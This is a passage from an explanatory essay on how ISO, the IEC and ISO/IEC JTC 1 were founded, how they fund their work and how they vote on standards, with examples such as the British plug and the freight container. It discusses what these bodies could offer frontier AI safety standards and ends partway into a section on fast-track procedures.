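# International standards bodies as a model for frontier AI safety standards

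## What a technical standard is and why frontier AI developers are being asked for one

International standards bodies draft and approve technical standards, which are documents that set out how people in many countries make, test, describe or manage something. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both work through national members, and their standards cover subjects as different as electrical equipment, medical devices, corporate risk management and artificial intelligence. Governments have also founded organisations by treaty that set standards, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

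In 2026, governments and AI companies proposed that a US-led forum or a UN-backed institution do similar work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each developer of these models now writes its own safety rules and picks its own danger thresholds, so outsiders have no common measure for judging them.

### The definition

ISO and the IEC both define a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and that has been agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body (*standard*, in the IEC's online dictionary Electropedia, 2013). Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, but it doesn't require unanimity. According to a note to the definition, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. This condition is hard to meet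 for frontier AI because researchers are still working out how to test for its dangers.

Some scholars define "standard" more broadly. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi cite a definition by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli that covers any rule from an expert body that in practice prescribes quality or performance, including rules from business consortia. Roberts and Ziosi use the ISO/IEC definition because the broader one covers too many dissimilar documents. However, AI safety institutes (state-backed bodies that test advanced AI) and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum publish guidance and benchmarks that often serve the same purpose as formal standards. Some of the 50 standards experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed saw this overlap as one reason few organisations adopt formal standards.

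Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary until a statute, a regulator or a contract requires it. Following a standard does not guarantee compliance with the law, and BSI, the British standards body, prints a warning to that effect in its standards. A company policy lacks the outside consensus behind a standard, since one organisation writes it for itself and can rewrite it. A benchmark is narrower than either, consisting of a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. A standard could use a benchmark as its test and specify what score is too high and what the developer must then do.

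### Four kinds of standard

Vocabulary standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, does this for AI, and Roberts and Ziosi report that its drafters are adding terms for advanced systems.

A test method sets out how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same object get comparable results. The IEEE, an engineering association that also publishes standards, has a project, P3419, to establish criteria for evaluating large language models.

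Performance requirements state the result a product must reach. For frontier AI, the obvious candidate is a safety threshold. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, gives this as an example of what a group of like-minded countries might standardise, though no body had agreed such a threshold at the time of writing.

Management system standards govern how an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. Roberts and Ziosi say companies are beginning to use it, citing documents from Anthropic and Infosys, but they call this an exception to generally low uptake. Certification gives evidence about a company's procedures but no direct evidence about what a particular model can do.

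Fort observed in 2024 that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and were moving on to process and management, but that more work was needed on measurement, testing and performance. Comparing dangerous capabilities would depend on standards in those last three areas.

Interface standards, such as those for railway gauges, are another large category, but Roberts and Ziosi find little demand for them in AI. Companies adopt interface standards without much prompting because products that don't work with others are hard to sell. Safety standards mostly protect people other than the firm that pays for compliance, so their adoption usually depends on regulation, reputation or commercial pressure. Almost all frontier AI standards would be safety standards.

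### From draft to effect

A standard passes through several hands before it changes what anyone does:

1. A committee of experts drafts the text.
2. The standards body approves and publishes it.
3. A legislature, a regulator or a buyer makes it a condition of doing business.
4. Someone checks whether a given product or organisation meets it.
5. An accreditation body checks the checkers.

The third step can take several forms. Governments cite standards in legislation, which makes a voluntary standard mandatory and spares officials from writing the technical detail. Large buyers can demand certificates from their suppliers, although Roberts and Ziosi doubt this would work as well for AI, because general-purpose models have customers in every sector and no single group of buyers has much leverage. A World Trade Organization agreement adds some pressure by encouraging countries to base technical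 regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the country's aims.

The fourth step is generally called conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. Testing uses a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the object being assessed. Inspection examines the object and may rely on professional judgement. An audit, often of a management system, gathers information and objectively evaluates how far the requirements are met.

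ISO/IEC classify assessments by who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product and issues a declaration. A second party has a user's interest in the product, and ISO/IEC include both purchasers and regulators that protect the public in this category. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, and only its statement counts as certification. Work by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Under these definitions, a firm that an AI developer hires and directs to probe its model is not an independent assessor.

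Accreditation is a third party's formal finding that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO does not issue certificates itself; outside certification bodies do. It advises customers to look for an accredited body, but accreditation is not compulsory. Accreditation bodies have an international association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which in 2026 took over from the IAF, a forum for the bodies that oversee certifiers. Countries can also sign mutual recognition agreements to accept one another's test results and certificates, so that exporters need not repeat the tests in every market.

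### A British plug

BS 1363, the standard for the three-pin British plug, shows how a standard is made and what it contains. A BSI committee on electrical accessories, PEL/23, prepared the current text. BSI puts a draft out for public comment and resolves the comments before approving it. The part on plugs, BSI's *13 A plugs, socket-outlets, adaptors and connection units* (2023), is 78 pages long. It specifies dimensions, materials (brass parts that carry current must contain at least 58% copper) and tests, including a tumbling barrel for mechanical strength and a glowing wire for resistance to fire. BSI's drafting rules favour sentences of the form "when tested as described, the product shall", so that each requirement comes with a way to check it.

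Nothing in that document obliges a manufacturer to use it. The obligation comes from *The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994*. According to the Department of Trade & Industry's *Electrical Equipment* (2007), the British government introduced the regulations amid concern about the many counterfeit and unsafe plugs on the market. Manufacturers already had to match the pin shape for their plugs to fit British sockets, but a plug could fit without passing the fire test.

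The regulations, as made in 1994, required an officially recognized assessor, called a notified body, to approve each type of plug. The assessor had to be satisfied that the type conformed to BS 1363 and, from samples, that normal production would keep conforming. The regulations were stricter than the standard in one respect, because a plug that failed a type test could not pass on a retest, even where BS 1363 would have allowed it. But they let the assessor approve a construction that differed from the standard if it was equally safe. An approval lasted at most seven years, and the manufacturer had to report any design change.

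The government cited the edition of BS 1363 in force on 5 July 1994, and BSI has revised the text since. The Department of Trade & Industry's guidance therefore treated newer British standards as acceptable under a clause on equivalent safety. With a dated reference, manufacturers know exactly what the law requires, but the law is tied to an ageing text. That is a minor drawback for plugs, but it would be much more serious for a standard on AI models, where a test can go out of date within months.

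BSI's *Electrical accessories safety for manufacturers* offers the BSI Kitemark as one route to the required approval. The group's certifying company, BSI Assurance UK, is overseen by the national accreditation body, UKAS. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists the products for which the company may issue accredited certificates, from roofing slates to fire extinguishers, and the international standard it must meet as a product certifier, ISO/IEC 17065. Local trading standards officers can take action to remove an unsafe plug from sale. BSI publishes standards and certifies products through separate companies, whereas ISO does not certify at all. Anyone designing a standards body for frontier AI would have to choose between those arrangements.

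### What a frontier AI standard would have to fix

Plug makers and regulators wrote the rules after long experience of how plugs fail, and every plug of an approved type is meant to be the same. The hazards of frontier AI, by contrast, are partly conjectural, and developers update their models often. A standard for frontier AI would have to settle at least five matters.

A frontier AI standard would need to specify which models it covers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) adopts a common description of frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". As a legal boundary, this is circular, because a developer would have to test a model for danger to learn whether the duty to test applied. A proxy such as the computing power used in training avoids this problem, but it can miss a small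 model that is unusually capable.

A usable method for testing dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, has to specify the tasks, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards are switched on and when in development the test takes place. Changing any of these may change the same model's result. Ziosi and colleagues also ask developers to explain how they get from test results to a judgement about how severe and how likely the harm is, a step developers often leave implicit.

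Model weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. ISO/IEC 27001 is an existing general standard for information security. A frontier standard would also have to specify how strong an attacker the protections must withstand, since criminal gangs and state intelligence services require very different defences.

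The developers are ahead of the standards bodies on incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues found that the general risk standards, ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, while Microsoft and Anthropic have procedures for it. Those procedures lack a common definition of an incident, a deadline and an agreed recipient.

A frontier standard would also need to settle who may audit developers. Developers' policies mention outside experts but differ on what triggers their involvement and how far it goes, and risk management standards rarely include third-party testing of this kind. A frontier standard could adopt the test of independence in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, but it would still have to specify how much access to the model auditors get and who accredits them in a field with so few qualified assessors.

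### Why the developers' own frameworks are hard to compare

Developers partly address these questions in their safety frameworks, which are company policies that set capability thresholds and the steps the company will take when a model reaches one. Governments and companies endorsed such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The five frameworks had similar outlines but differed in their terms, processes and the people responsible. Anthropic gave a central role to a single Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI to a Safety Advisory Group. Each company largely decided how much to publish.

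Thresholds are the hardest part of the frameworks to compare. The frameworks often did not explain why a threshold was set where it was or what level of risk it represented. If one company reports that its model has crossed a threshold and another reports that its model has not, the first model is not necessarily more dangerous, because the companies may have set different thresholds or run different tests.

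Existing international standards would not fill the gap as they stand. Ziosi and colleagues find that they have a mature vocabulary and require organisations to justify their risk criteria, but are abstract and slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC every three to twelve. Roberts and Ziosi go further, arguing that the traditional bodies suit well-established problems and should leave detailed technical specifications for frontier AI to newer, more agile institutions working in partnership with them. Their evidence comes from interviews about fairness in language models, a dispute over values as much as measurement, so it may not fully apply to securing model weights or testing for hacking skill, although the objection about speed applies equally there.

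Fort's paper suggests why the choice of forum is difficult. It rates possible groupings on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. A group of the ten countries and the European Union that signed a declaration at Seoul rates high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A globally inclusive group, modelled on the ISO/IEC committee for AI, rates high on legitimacy but low on the other two. These are one author's judgements, made before the 2026 proposals, but a US-led forum and a UN-backed institution face much the same trade-off. The older bodies have dealt with it through different rules on who votes, who pays, who inspects and what happens to a member that ignores the result. Their histories can help show which of those features would help a US-led or UN-backed effort, and which depend on conditions that frontier AI does not share.

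## How the IEC and ISO were founded

Engineers and their professional societies founded the IEC in 1906 and ISO in 1946. Each has one member per country, and neither gives governments a direct role. The founders reached this arrangement through disputes about units of measurement, wartime enemies and the independence of national bodies, and several of their compromises still shape how the organisations work.

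### The electrical engineers, 1904–1906

Exhibitors at the 1904 World's Fair in St Louis used electricity of many different voltages and frequencies, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation. An International Electrical Congress met in the city that September, and its government delegates unanimously called for a commission to consider standard names and ratings for electrical machinery. They handed the work to engineers through a resolution, reproduced in City, University of London's *International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)*, that asked for the cooperation of the world's technical societies.

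Scientists from national physical laboratories continued to define electrical units, and made quick progress partly because they left out countries without such laboratories. Engineers with professional and commercial interests formed the IEC. Yates and Murphy (2007), in *Coordinating International Standards*, reconstruct the founding meeting from its minutes. Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers organised it with help from its American counterpart, and 33 delegates from 13 countries met at the Hotel Cecil in London on 26 and 27 June 1906.

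The British hosts had circulated draft rules, and several delegates arrived with amendments. C. O. Mailloux, an American, thought it unwise to adopt the rules all at once. He proposed a subcommittee with one representative from each country, and it then worked through the text. Industrialists took part from the start. The chairman, Alexander Siemens, ran the British division of the German company Siemens, and Japan's delegate had founded Toshiba.

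Each country received one vote in the IEC, whatever its size. A country's technical societies would form its national committee, or its government would appoint one if the country had no such societies. The IEC would publish a decision as its own only if the vote was unanimous. Otherwise, it would publish the names of the countries on each side.

### A federation and a wartime committee

The IEC covered only electrical technology. After the First World War, the secretaries of Europe's national standards bodies began meeting informally, and in 1926 the national bodies founded a general organisation, the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA). Charles Le Maistre, a British engineer and the IEC's first general secretary, drafted an ambitious plan for it. The American body objected that the plan put too much emphasis on creating international standards, and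 that members should first exchange the standards they already had. The final constitution followed the American view.

ISA never overcame the division between countries that used inches and countries that used metric units, and even had separate inch and metric committees for screw threads. ISO's *Friendship Among Equals* (1997), a book of recollections with historical notes, says that Britain joined only just before the Second World War and that the United States never took part in the work. Yates and Murphy, who used the American body's minutes, find that Britain was active from the beginning and that the United States joined on 16 October 1929. Their account rests on better evidence, but they agree that neither country ever participated fully. ISA did agree on a conversion ratio between inches and millimetres, and on the paper sizes that include A4.

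A weakness in ISA's rules contributed to its end. Its officers' authority depended on a general meeting at least every three years, and the last one took place in 1939, so by 1942 it was doubtful that anyone could act for the organisation. The IEC also stopped work during the war, but Büthe and Alshadafan (2023) point out in *The International Electrotechnical Commission* that the IEC's simpler rules let Le Maistre remain in office until the members could meet again.

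The British, American and Canadian standards bodies led the creation of the United Nations Standards Coordinating Committee (UNSCC), which began work on 1 July 1944. "United Nations" then meant the wartime Allies, and the committee excluded enemy and neutral countries. Occupied countries such as France and Belgium joined after their liberation. The committee had a practical purpose, since the *Economist* estimated that differences between British and American screw threads had added at least £25 million to the cost of the war. It started too late to help much with the fighting. Its founders had authorised it for only two years, so they soon had to decide what would replace it.

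### The bargains behind ISO, 1945–1947

The UNSCC convened delegates from 11 countries in New York in October 1945. Germany, Italy and Japan did not take part. American leaders preferred to create a new organisation rather than revive ISA, partly because ISA's members had included enemy countries.

The hardest question was whether the new organisation would set standards or only coordinate national ones. Percy Good, the lead British delegate, insisted that only national bodies could establish standards and that no standard should be called international without unanimous support. When a Chinese delegate proposed a way of handling the two measurement systems, Good replied that Britain would not discuss the matter at all. The delegates gradually moved away from his position. They gave the administration of each technical committee to a national body, so national bodies still appeared to be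 in charge. Later they allowed the organisation to publish recommendations if no member objected, and they dropped the word "coordinating" from its proposed name.

Membership was also disputed. Harold Osborne, the American engineer who chaired the New York meeting, wanted to let countries without a national standards body create one in order to join, as the IEC did. He lost, and many poorer countries stayed out. Yates and Murphy hypothesize that Britain, France and the Netherlands wanted to keep control over standards in their colonies.

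The Soviet Union asked for Russian to have the same status as English and French. A small group agreed, on condition that the Soviet member did the translating. The Soviet delegates also wanted five permanent seats on the governing council. They settled for an arrangement in which five members, including the Soviet one, would keep their seats for the first five years and then rotate like the rest. The IEC agreed to affiliate as ISO's electrical division provided it kept its name and technical procedures.

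ISO's founding conference opened in London on 14 October 1946, with 65 delegates from 25 countries. The organisers had planned to merge the UNSCC and ISA, but Huber-Ruf, a Swiss engineer and ISA's former secretary, claimed that he still held office and should run the new organisation. The delegates closed the joint conference on its first morning and reopened it without ISA. Willy Kuert, a Swiss delegate, later told ISO that his delegation had feared the winners of the war would dominate the organisation, but the mood became friendly. Delegates chose Geneva as the headquarters by a margin of one vote.

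ISO's constitution needed approval from 15 national bodies. Some members of the American body disliked the choice of Geneva as headquarters and the status of the Russian language, but its board decided to ratify first and ask for changes later. Denmark sent the fifteenth approval on 23 February 1947. ISO and the IEC then worked to admit the defeated Axis countries and to keep the Soviet Union as a member, Yates told MIT Sloan.

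ISO had published only two recommendations by its fifth anniversary and 57 by its tenth. It intended them to influence national standards, which businesses continued to use. Output rose sharply in the 1960s, when members approved about 1,400 documents.

### Why the founders avoided a treaty

The IEC's founders deliberately chose to make it non-governmental. Büthe and Alshadafan suggest that starting this way was easy because engineering societies already existed in almost every industrial country and their leading members knew one another. They also suggest that governments had little to fight over, because common standards in a young industry opened many new markets and closed few.

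A treaty would have required action by legislatures, which could be slow. In 1919 an international commission on aircraft standards asked the American standards committee to set up a US branch, and the committee decided it could do nothing until Congress took up the matter. Governments did later create a treaty organisation for aviation, ICAO. Control also mattered. Also in 1919, the director of the US National Bureau of Standards proposed that his bureau set the nation's standards, with the engineers as advisers. The engineers kept control of their committee, although they had already invited government departments to join it.

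Because each country had only one member, the organisations could claim to represent nations without seating their governments. The rule also suited the national bodies, since a country's companies could influence international standards only through them. The term "non-governmental" fits the international organisations better than it fits some of their members. The Soviet government decided that its engineers would take part in the postwar talks, and some of the IEC's national committees today are government entities.

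The arrangement may have helped ISO survive the Cold War. Yates and Murphy note that the Soviet Union withdrew from the negotiations over the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at about the time it was joining ISO. They find it surprising that private-sector leaders could accommodate Soviet concerns more easily than government negotiators could. But the stakes were also lower, and it is much easier to agree on the wording of a screw-thread standard than on the rules of world finance.

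Historians disagree about the engineers' motives. In *Engineering Rules* (2019), Yates and Murphy present private standard setting as separate from commerce and politics, with its own logic and rooted in engineers' commitment to the public good. In *Engineers as Visionaries?*, a review of the book, Büthe argues that commercial interests and coalition building also play a significant part, and that civil society groups are mostly absent.

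The early minutes support both views. Le Maistre told the Americans in 1919 that cooperation among engineers would help keep the peace. Comfort Adams, who chaired the American committee, argued that standards would raise productivity and so reduce the risk of a "Bolshevik movement". Both men expected industry to benefit, though neither was simply representing a company.

### Who pays, and whom that favours

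The IEC's national committees at first paid equal shares of its central costs. By 1938 the dues depended on the importance of each country's electrical industry and ranged from £50 to £175 a year, according to LONSEA's *International Electrotechnical Commission*. At the London conference of 1946, one delegate proposed that each ISO member set its own dues. The others preferred a formula based on population and economic strength.

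ISO's early dues were small. Roger Maréchal, who joined the staff in 1949, remembered a minimum of $500 a year and $6,000 for each of the five largest countries, one of which never paid. The secretariat had about five people when he arrived. The council raised dues by 50% in 1957 and by another 30% a decade later to keep up with the work.

The IEC has never had a guaranteed public income. It relies on fees from its national committees, sales of its standards and the time of technical experts, who come overwhelmingly from the private sector. In 1921, the American standards committee applied for support from the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, which replied that industry should do the work.

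This system favours companies and countries that can afford to send people to meetings year after year. The largest contributors of money and committee staff have automatic seats on the IEC board that oversees its technical committees. The IEC's president and vice-presidents usually keep their company jobs while they serve, although the rules require them to act only in the IEC's interest. National bodies must also staff the committees they administer, which even rich ones cannot always afford. BSI won the right to run three of the four subcommittees of ISO's committee on freight containers, then gave two back for lack of money.

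Poorer countries and consumers have had less influence. Olle Sturén, who ran ISO from 1968 to 1986, described the early organisation as mainly a European club. In 1968 ISO created a cheaper class of membership for developing countries, and in 1980 the ISO council recommended that they hold six of its 18 seats. Büthe and Alshadafan still list securing meaningful consumer participation among the IEC's unresolved problems.

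A frontier AI standards body funded in this way would depend on even fewer organizations. A handful of developers employ many of the people who understand the most capable models, and those developers would also have to follow the standards.

### The freight container

Containers were useful only if the same box could travel by truck, train and ship, so rival industries and countries had to agree on its size and fittings. Vince Grey, an American engineer who was secretary and later chairman of ISO's container committee, TC 104, gives an insider's account in ISO's book.

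Interest began in the United States, where Grey and two colleagues called together organisations with a stake in containers towards the end of 1957. They formed a national committee of 75 trade associations and technical societies. The Americans then proposed an ISO committee and offered their own standard as its first working document. Other countries wanted the international standard to match containers they already used.

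The committee avoided choosing between container sizes. It called the new 10-, 20-, 30- and 40-foot boxes Series 1. Series 2 covered sizes already in use on European railways, which the metric countries wanted to keep, and Series 3 covered Eastern European sizes at the Soviet Union's request. The first edition of the standard, ISO 668, included all three, so no delegation had to accept defeat in committee. Buyers chose Series 1 for the new service, and several meetings later the committee dropped the other two.

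The corner fittings needed a single standard design, because cranes lift containers by them and vehicles use them to hold containers in place. The members first had to agree on a test. American railway wagons had cushioned couplings that absorbed some of the shock in collisions, while wagons in some other countries collided at higher speeds without cushioning. The committee set test loads that would cover worldwide use, and the American fitting failed when engineers in Detroit tested it during the committee's 1965 meeting in The Hague.

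At one meeting, a small group that included senior company executives designed a stronger fitting and the full committee adopted it. Buyers then began to specify it in their orders. The last documents needed to order a complete ISO container came out of a meeting in Moscow in 1967, about ten years after the first American discussions. Grey says orders then grew quickly because companies no longer feared buying the wrong containers.

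Patents could have been another obstacle, since a standard that depends on one company's invention gives that company power over everyone who uses the standard. Opportimes (2026), a news outlet citing a World Bank report, reports that the American shipping entrepreneur Malcom McLean gave ISO free licences to his container patents. This secondhand account is brief and doesn't explain how the committee and McLean reached the arrangement.

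The corner-fitting compromise would work better for frontier AI than the compromise on sizes. The corner-fitting dispute ended because everyone had accepted the test before seeing the result, and agreeing on a test in advance would be just as valuable in a dispute over whether a model is dangerous. The compromise on sizes relied on buyers to pick the best option, which suits an interface standard, but if a safety standard offered several thresholds, developers might choose the cheapest to meet.

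### How trade law gave the standards more weight

ISO and IEC standards gained force when governments began to treat differences between national technical rules as barriers to trade. A 1980 code under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which countries could choose to join, called on its signatories to play a full part in preparing international standards for products. In the 1990s, governments made the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade part of the treaty that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), so it binds every WTO member. Under the agreement, a country that regulates the safety of electrical appliances, for example, should normally base its rules on the relevant IEC standard if that standard can achieve the regulation's purpose.

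The agreement made it valuable for an organisation to count as an international standards body. ISO and the IEC lobbied for it to include their joint code of good practice and to name no other international standards body except the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. Both efforts succeeded, according to Büthe and Alshadafan. This raised the status of the three organisations but did not formally give them exclusive rights. Other bodies can still claim that their standards are international. A new forum for frontier AI could do the same, but it would lack the recognition that ISO and the IEC already have.

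A new forum could also draft a standard itself and submit it to one of the established bodies. Sony and Philips developed the audio CD format in 1979 and 1980, and the IEC has maintained it as an international standard since 1987. When the IEC takes over a standard this way, holders of essential patents commit to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. According to Büthe and Alshadafan, the drawback is that the IEC gives its authority to texts written without its procedures or input.

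The agreement concerns trade in goods, so it is less certain to apply to AI models. It easily covers rules for a machine or medical device that contains AI. A frontier model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and rules on how its developer tests it or protects its weights may fall outside the agreement. Governments that want common standards for those models should not assume that existing trade law would lead other countries to adopt them.

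## ISO/IEC JTC 1: how two committees merged and how a standard is voted

By the 1980s ISO and the IEC each had a committee on information technology. In 1987 they merged the two into Joint Technical Committee 1, or JTC 1, which has a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42. A formal ISO/IEC standard for frontier AI would most naturally start there. JTC 1 now follows the same procedures as every other ISO and IEC committee, so its path from proposal to published standard also shows how both organisations approve standards.

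### Two committees for one technology

ISO created its computer committee, TC 97, in 1960. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SD 2 History*, it did so partly because a national committee on computers was about to form in the United States. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US national body, accepted ISO's offer of the secretariat, which administers the committee, including its documents and ballots. Earlier that year, ISO had set up a separate committee for office machines, when office machines still seemed distinct from computers. By 1981 the distinction had blurred, and ISO merged the office machines committee into TC 97.

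Computers didn't fit neatly into the field of either ISO or the IEC, and each had its own committee for them. The IEC's was TC 83. The two committees could easily duplicate each other's work or publish standards for products that would not work together, so ISO and the IEC combined them into their first joint technical committee. Another IEC group, SC 47B, joined later.

JTC 1's main task was to write "base standards" for other committees to build on. Committees for fields such as banking and transport could add their own rules, and systems in different fields would still work together. JTC 1 later produced widely used standards for digital video, smart cards, programming languages and character sets.

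Merging the procedures took much longer. ISO and the IEC had different rules, and JTC 1 wrote its own, more detailed set in the hope of working faster. ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) still contained procedures that applied only to JTC 1. The latest edition of the directives for technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026) replaced that supplement and the separate ISO and IEC ones. All ISO and IEC committees now follow one rulebook for the first time, almost 40 years after the merger.

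### The layers of the committee

Each country has one vote in JTC 1. A country with separate members in ISO and the IEC must put one of them in charge and send a single delegation. National bodies can join as participating members (P-members), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as observers (O-members), which receive the documents and may comment and attend. JTC 1 had 25 P-members in 1996 and 49 in 2025, when it also had 58 observers. The 2025 count of P-members was a net increase of eight from the year before.

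ANSI held the secretariat of TC 97 and now holds that of JTC 1. The role gives ANSI influence but no extra vote, and in that role it must set aside any national position. The secretariat nominates the chair, whom the technical management boards of ISO and the IEC approve for up to six years, with a possible three-year extension. It also prepares drafts and, after consulting the chair, proposes how to handle members' comments. If two P-members disagree with a proposal to move a draft forward, the committee must discuss it at a meeting.

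Subcommittees do most of the technical work. JTC 1 had 24 of them in 2025, covering subjects such as character sets, software engineering, programming languages and information security (SC 27). To create a subcommittee, JTC 1 needs a two-thirds vote of its P-members, at least five members willing to take part and a national body willing to run the secretariat.

Below the subcommittees are working groups, where individual experts draft the text. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* counts over 4,500 experts across JTC 1, though the figure dates from when JTC 1 had only 35 P-members. Industry associations and other outside organisations can also send experts if they have a formal liaison with the committee. Organisations in category A, the closest kind of liaison,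 can propose new standards but cannot vote. An AI developer's staff could therefore help write a standard, but to affect the vote the company would have to persuade national bodies.

### One standard from proposal to review

Suppose a national body wants a standard method for testing whether an AI model can break into computer systems. It could first ask the subcommittee to explore the idea in a preliminary stage, which is optional and intended for subjects that are still immature. A preliminary project lapses if it does not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

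The formal proposal has to include at least an outline of the standard and name a project leader. The subcommittee's P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and at least five of the supporters must also commit experts (four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members). Few countries have companies that build frontier models, so finding five with the expertise might be difficult. If only a few members have the necessary knowledge, the rules let the committee ask the technical management board to accept fewer.

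A working group then writes a working draft and revises it until its experts reach consensus. The secretariat circulates the agreed text to the whole subcommittee as a committee draft. Members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. This is the main stage for settling technical disagreements, although the chair can skip it if the experts already agree.

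The chair judges, without a routine vote, whether the P-members have reached consensus on a committee draft, and may circulate further drafts until they do. Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and the committee's leaders decide which interests those are. They must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but they don't have to succeed. In the hacking example, the leaders would have to decide how much weight to give a handful of developers who might be the only companies the standard affected. If the chair is still unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the question.

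The next version, the enquiry draft, goes to all the national bodies, including those outside the subcommittee, for 12 weeks. They can vote yes, vote no or abstain, but they cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes. A no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a government that disliked the hacking test for political reasons would need to find a technical objection to it.

If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. If it passes but needs changes, the committee usually revises it and sends out a final draft for a six-week vote. Nobody can change the technical content at that point, and any comments are held for the next review. If the final draft passes, it should be published as an international standard within six weeks, and if it fails, it goes back to the committee.

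Every published standard carries a "stability date", the date until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years after publication. Before then, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, and each confirmation can last up to another 12 years. The committee may start a revision earlier, but it must go through drafting and voting again.

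The default periods for comments and votes add up to 38 weeks, excluding drafting and meetings. ISO or the IEC automatically cancels a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months of joining the work programme, but can extend this limit once by up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their test results does not count towards the limit. This exception is sensible for a new test method, but it means that a standard could take more than four years.

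Committees can also publish documents that are quicker to approve than an international standard. When the market urgently needs a document, a committee can publish a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority of the P-members in an eight-week ballot. It expires after six years at most unless the committee turns it into another kind of document. A Technical Specification, for subjects still under development, needs two-thirds of the P-members. Both can contain requirements, but neither has the full consensus behind an international standard. A committee can also ask for a maintenance agency to update a standard that needs frequent changes. That might suit a hacking test whose tasks had to change as models improved, since the agency could replace the tasks while the general method stayed fixed.

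### Counting the votes

An enquiry draft or final draft has to pass two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count in either test. The first test gives extra weight to the countries that do the committee's work. The second lets other countries block a text that the committee's own members support.

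If 35 P-members vote and nobody else does, the first test requires 24 votes in favour. But nine votes against are more than a quarter of 35, so they defeat the draft even if the other 26 members support it. The draft therefore needs 27 votes in favour, or 77%.

Votes from outside the committee can change the result in either direction:

| P-members, for–against | Other countries, for–against | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
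|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–9 | none | 74.3% | 25.7% | Fails |
| 27–8 | none | 77.1% | 22.9% | Passes |
| 24–11 | 9–0 | 68.6% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 30–5 | 14–11 | 85.7% | 26.7% | Fails |

In the third ballot, the standard passes only because nine countries that took no part in drafting it vote in favour. In the fourth, 11 such countries help to defeat a text that nearly all the P-members want. But only P-members' votes count in the first test, so 12 of the 35 P-members can always block a draft.

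These thresholds make it hard for one country to force a standard through. The United States runs the secretariat but has the same vote as any other member. If all 49 of the 2025 P-members voted and no other country did, 13 could block a text. A minority of governments that wanted weak AI rules, or none, could therefore stop JTC 1 from adopting strict ones.

### How the internet overtook Open Systems Interconnection

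One large failure in JTC 1's early history was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards for connecting computers from different manufacturers. When the committee began work in 1987, OSI was the most ambitious standards project in computing. It was already several years old, since TC 97 had reorganised its OSI subcommittees in 1984. Governments, major customers and computer manufacturers all supported it, and the International Telecommunication Union also worked on it.

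The internet and the World Wide Web grew rapidly in the early 1990s using a different set of protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. ISO/IEC JTC 1 admits that this made its work on OSI obsolete, apart from a few parts that proved useful on the internet.

The usual explanation is that the committees were too slow, and there is some evidence for it. In 1990, JTC 1 took an average of 58 months to produce a standard. It later treated this as a problem, and by 2001 it had cut the average to 34 months.

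Slow, formal procedures cannot be the whole explanation, because the same committee produced successful standards for video and smart cards. JTC 1 was also losing people. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many companies cut the central departments that had coordinated their experts' work on standards. The internet rose at almost the same time, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of the cuts.

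OSI probably also lost because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Once the internet was growing quickly, each new user gave others a reason to choose it over OSI. A faster committee might have published before that happened, but afterwards even a better or more official standard would have had little chance. JTC 1's account is short and comes from the organisation that lost, so it cannot show which cause mattered most, but it does show that support from governments and large manufacturers was not enough.

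Companies also wrote standards in industry consortia, which a change in US antitrust law had encouraged them to form. JTC 1's history cites an estimate of about 600 such consortia in information and communications technology. JTC 1 could not do all of this work itself, so it gave consortia an easier way to turn their specifications into international standards.

### The fast track and the PAS route

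Under the fast track, an outside organisation could submit a finished standard directly as a draft international standard, skipping the proposal, working draft and committee draft stages. National bodies had one month to review the text and five months to vote. If the vote failed, a ballot resolution meeting could change the text, and national bodies then had 30 days to change their votes.

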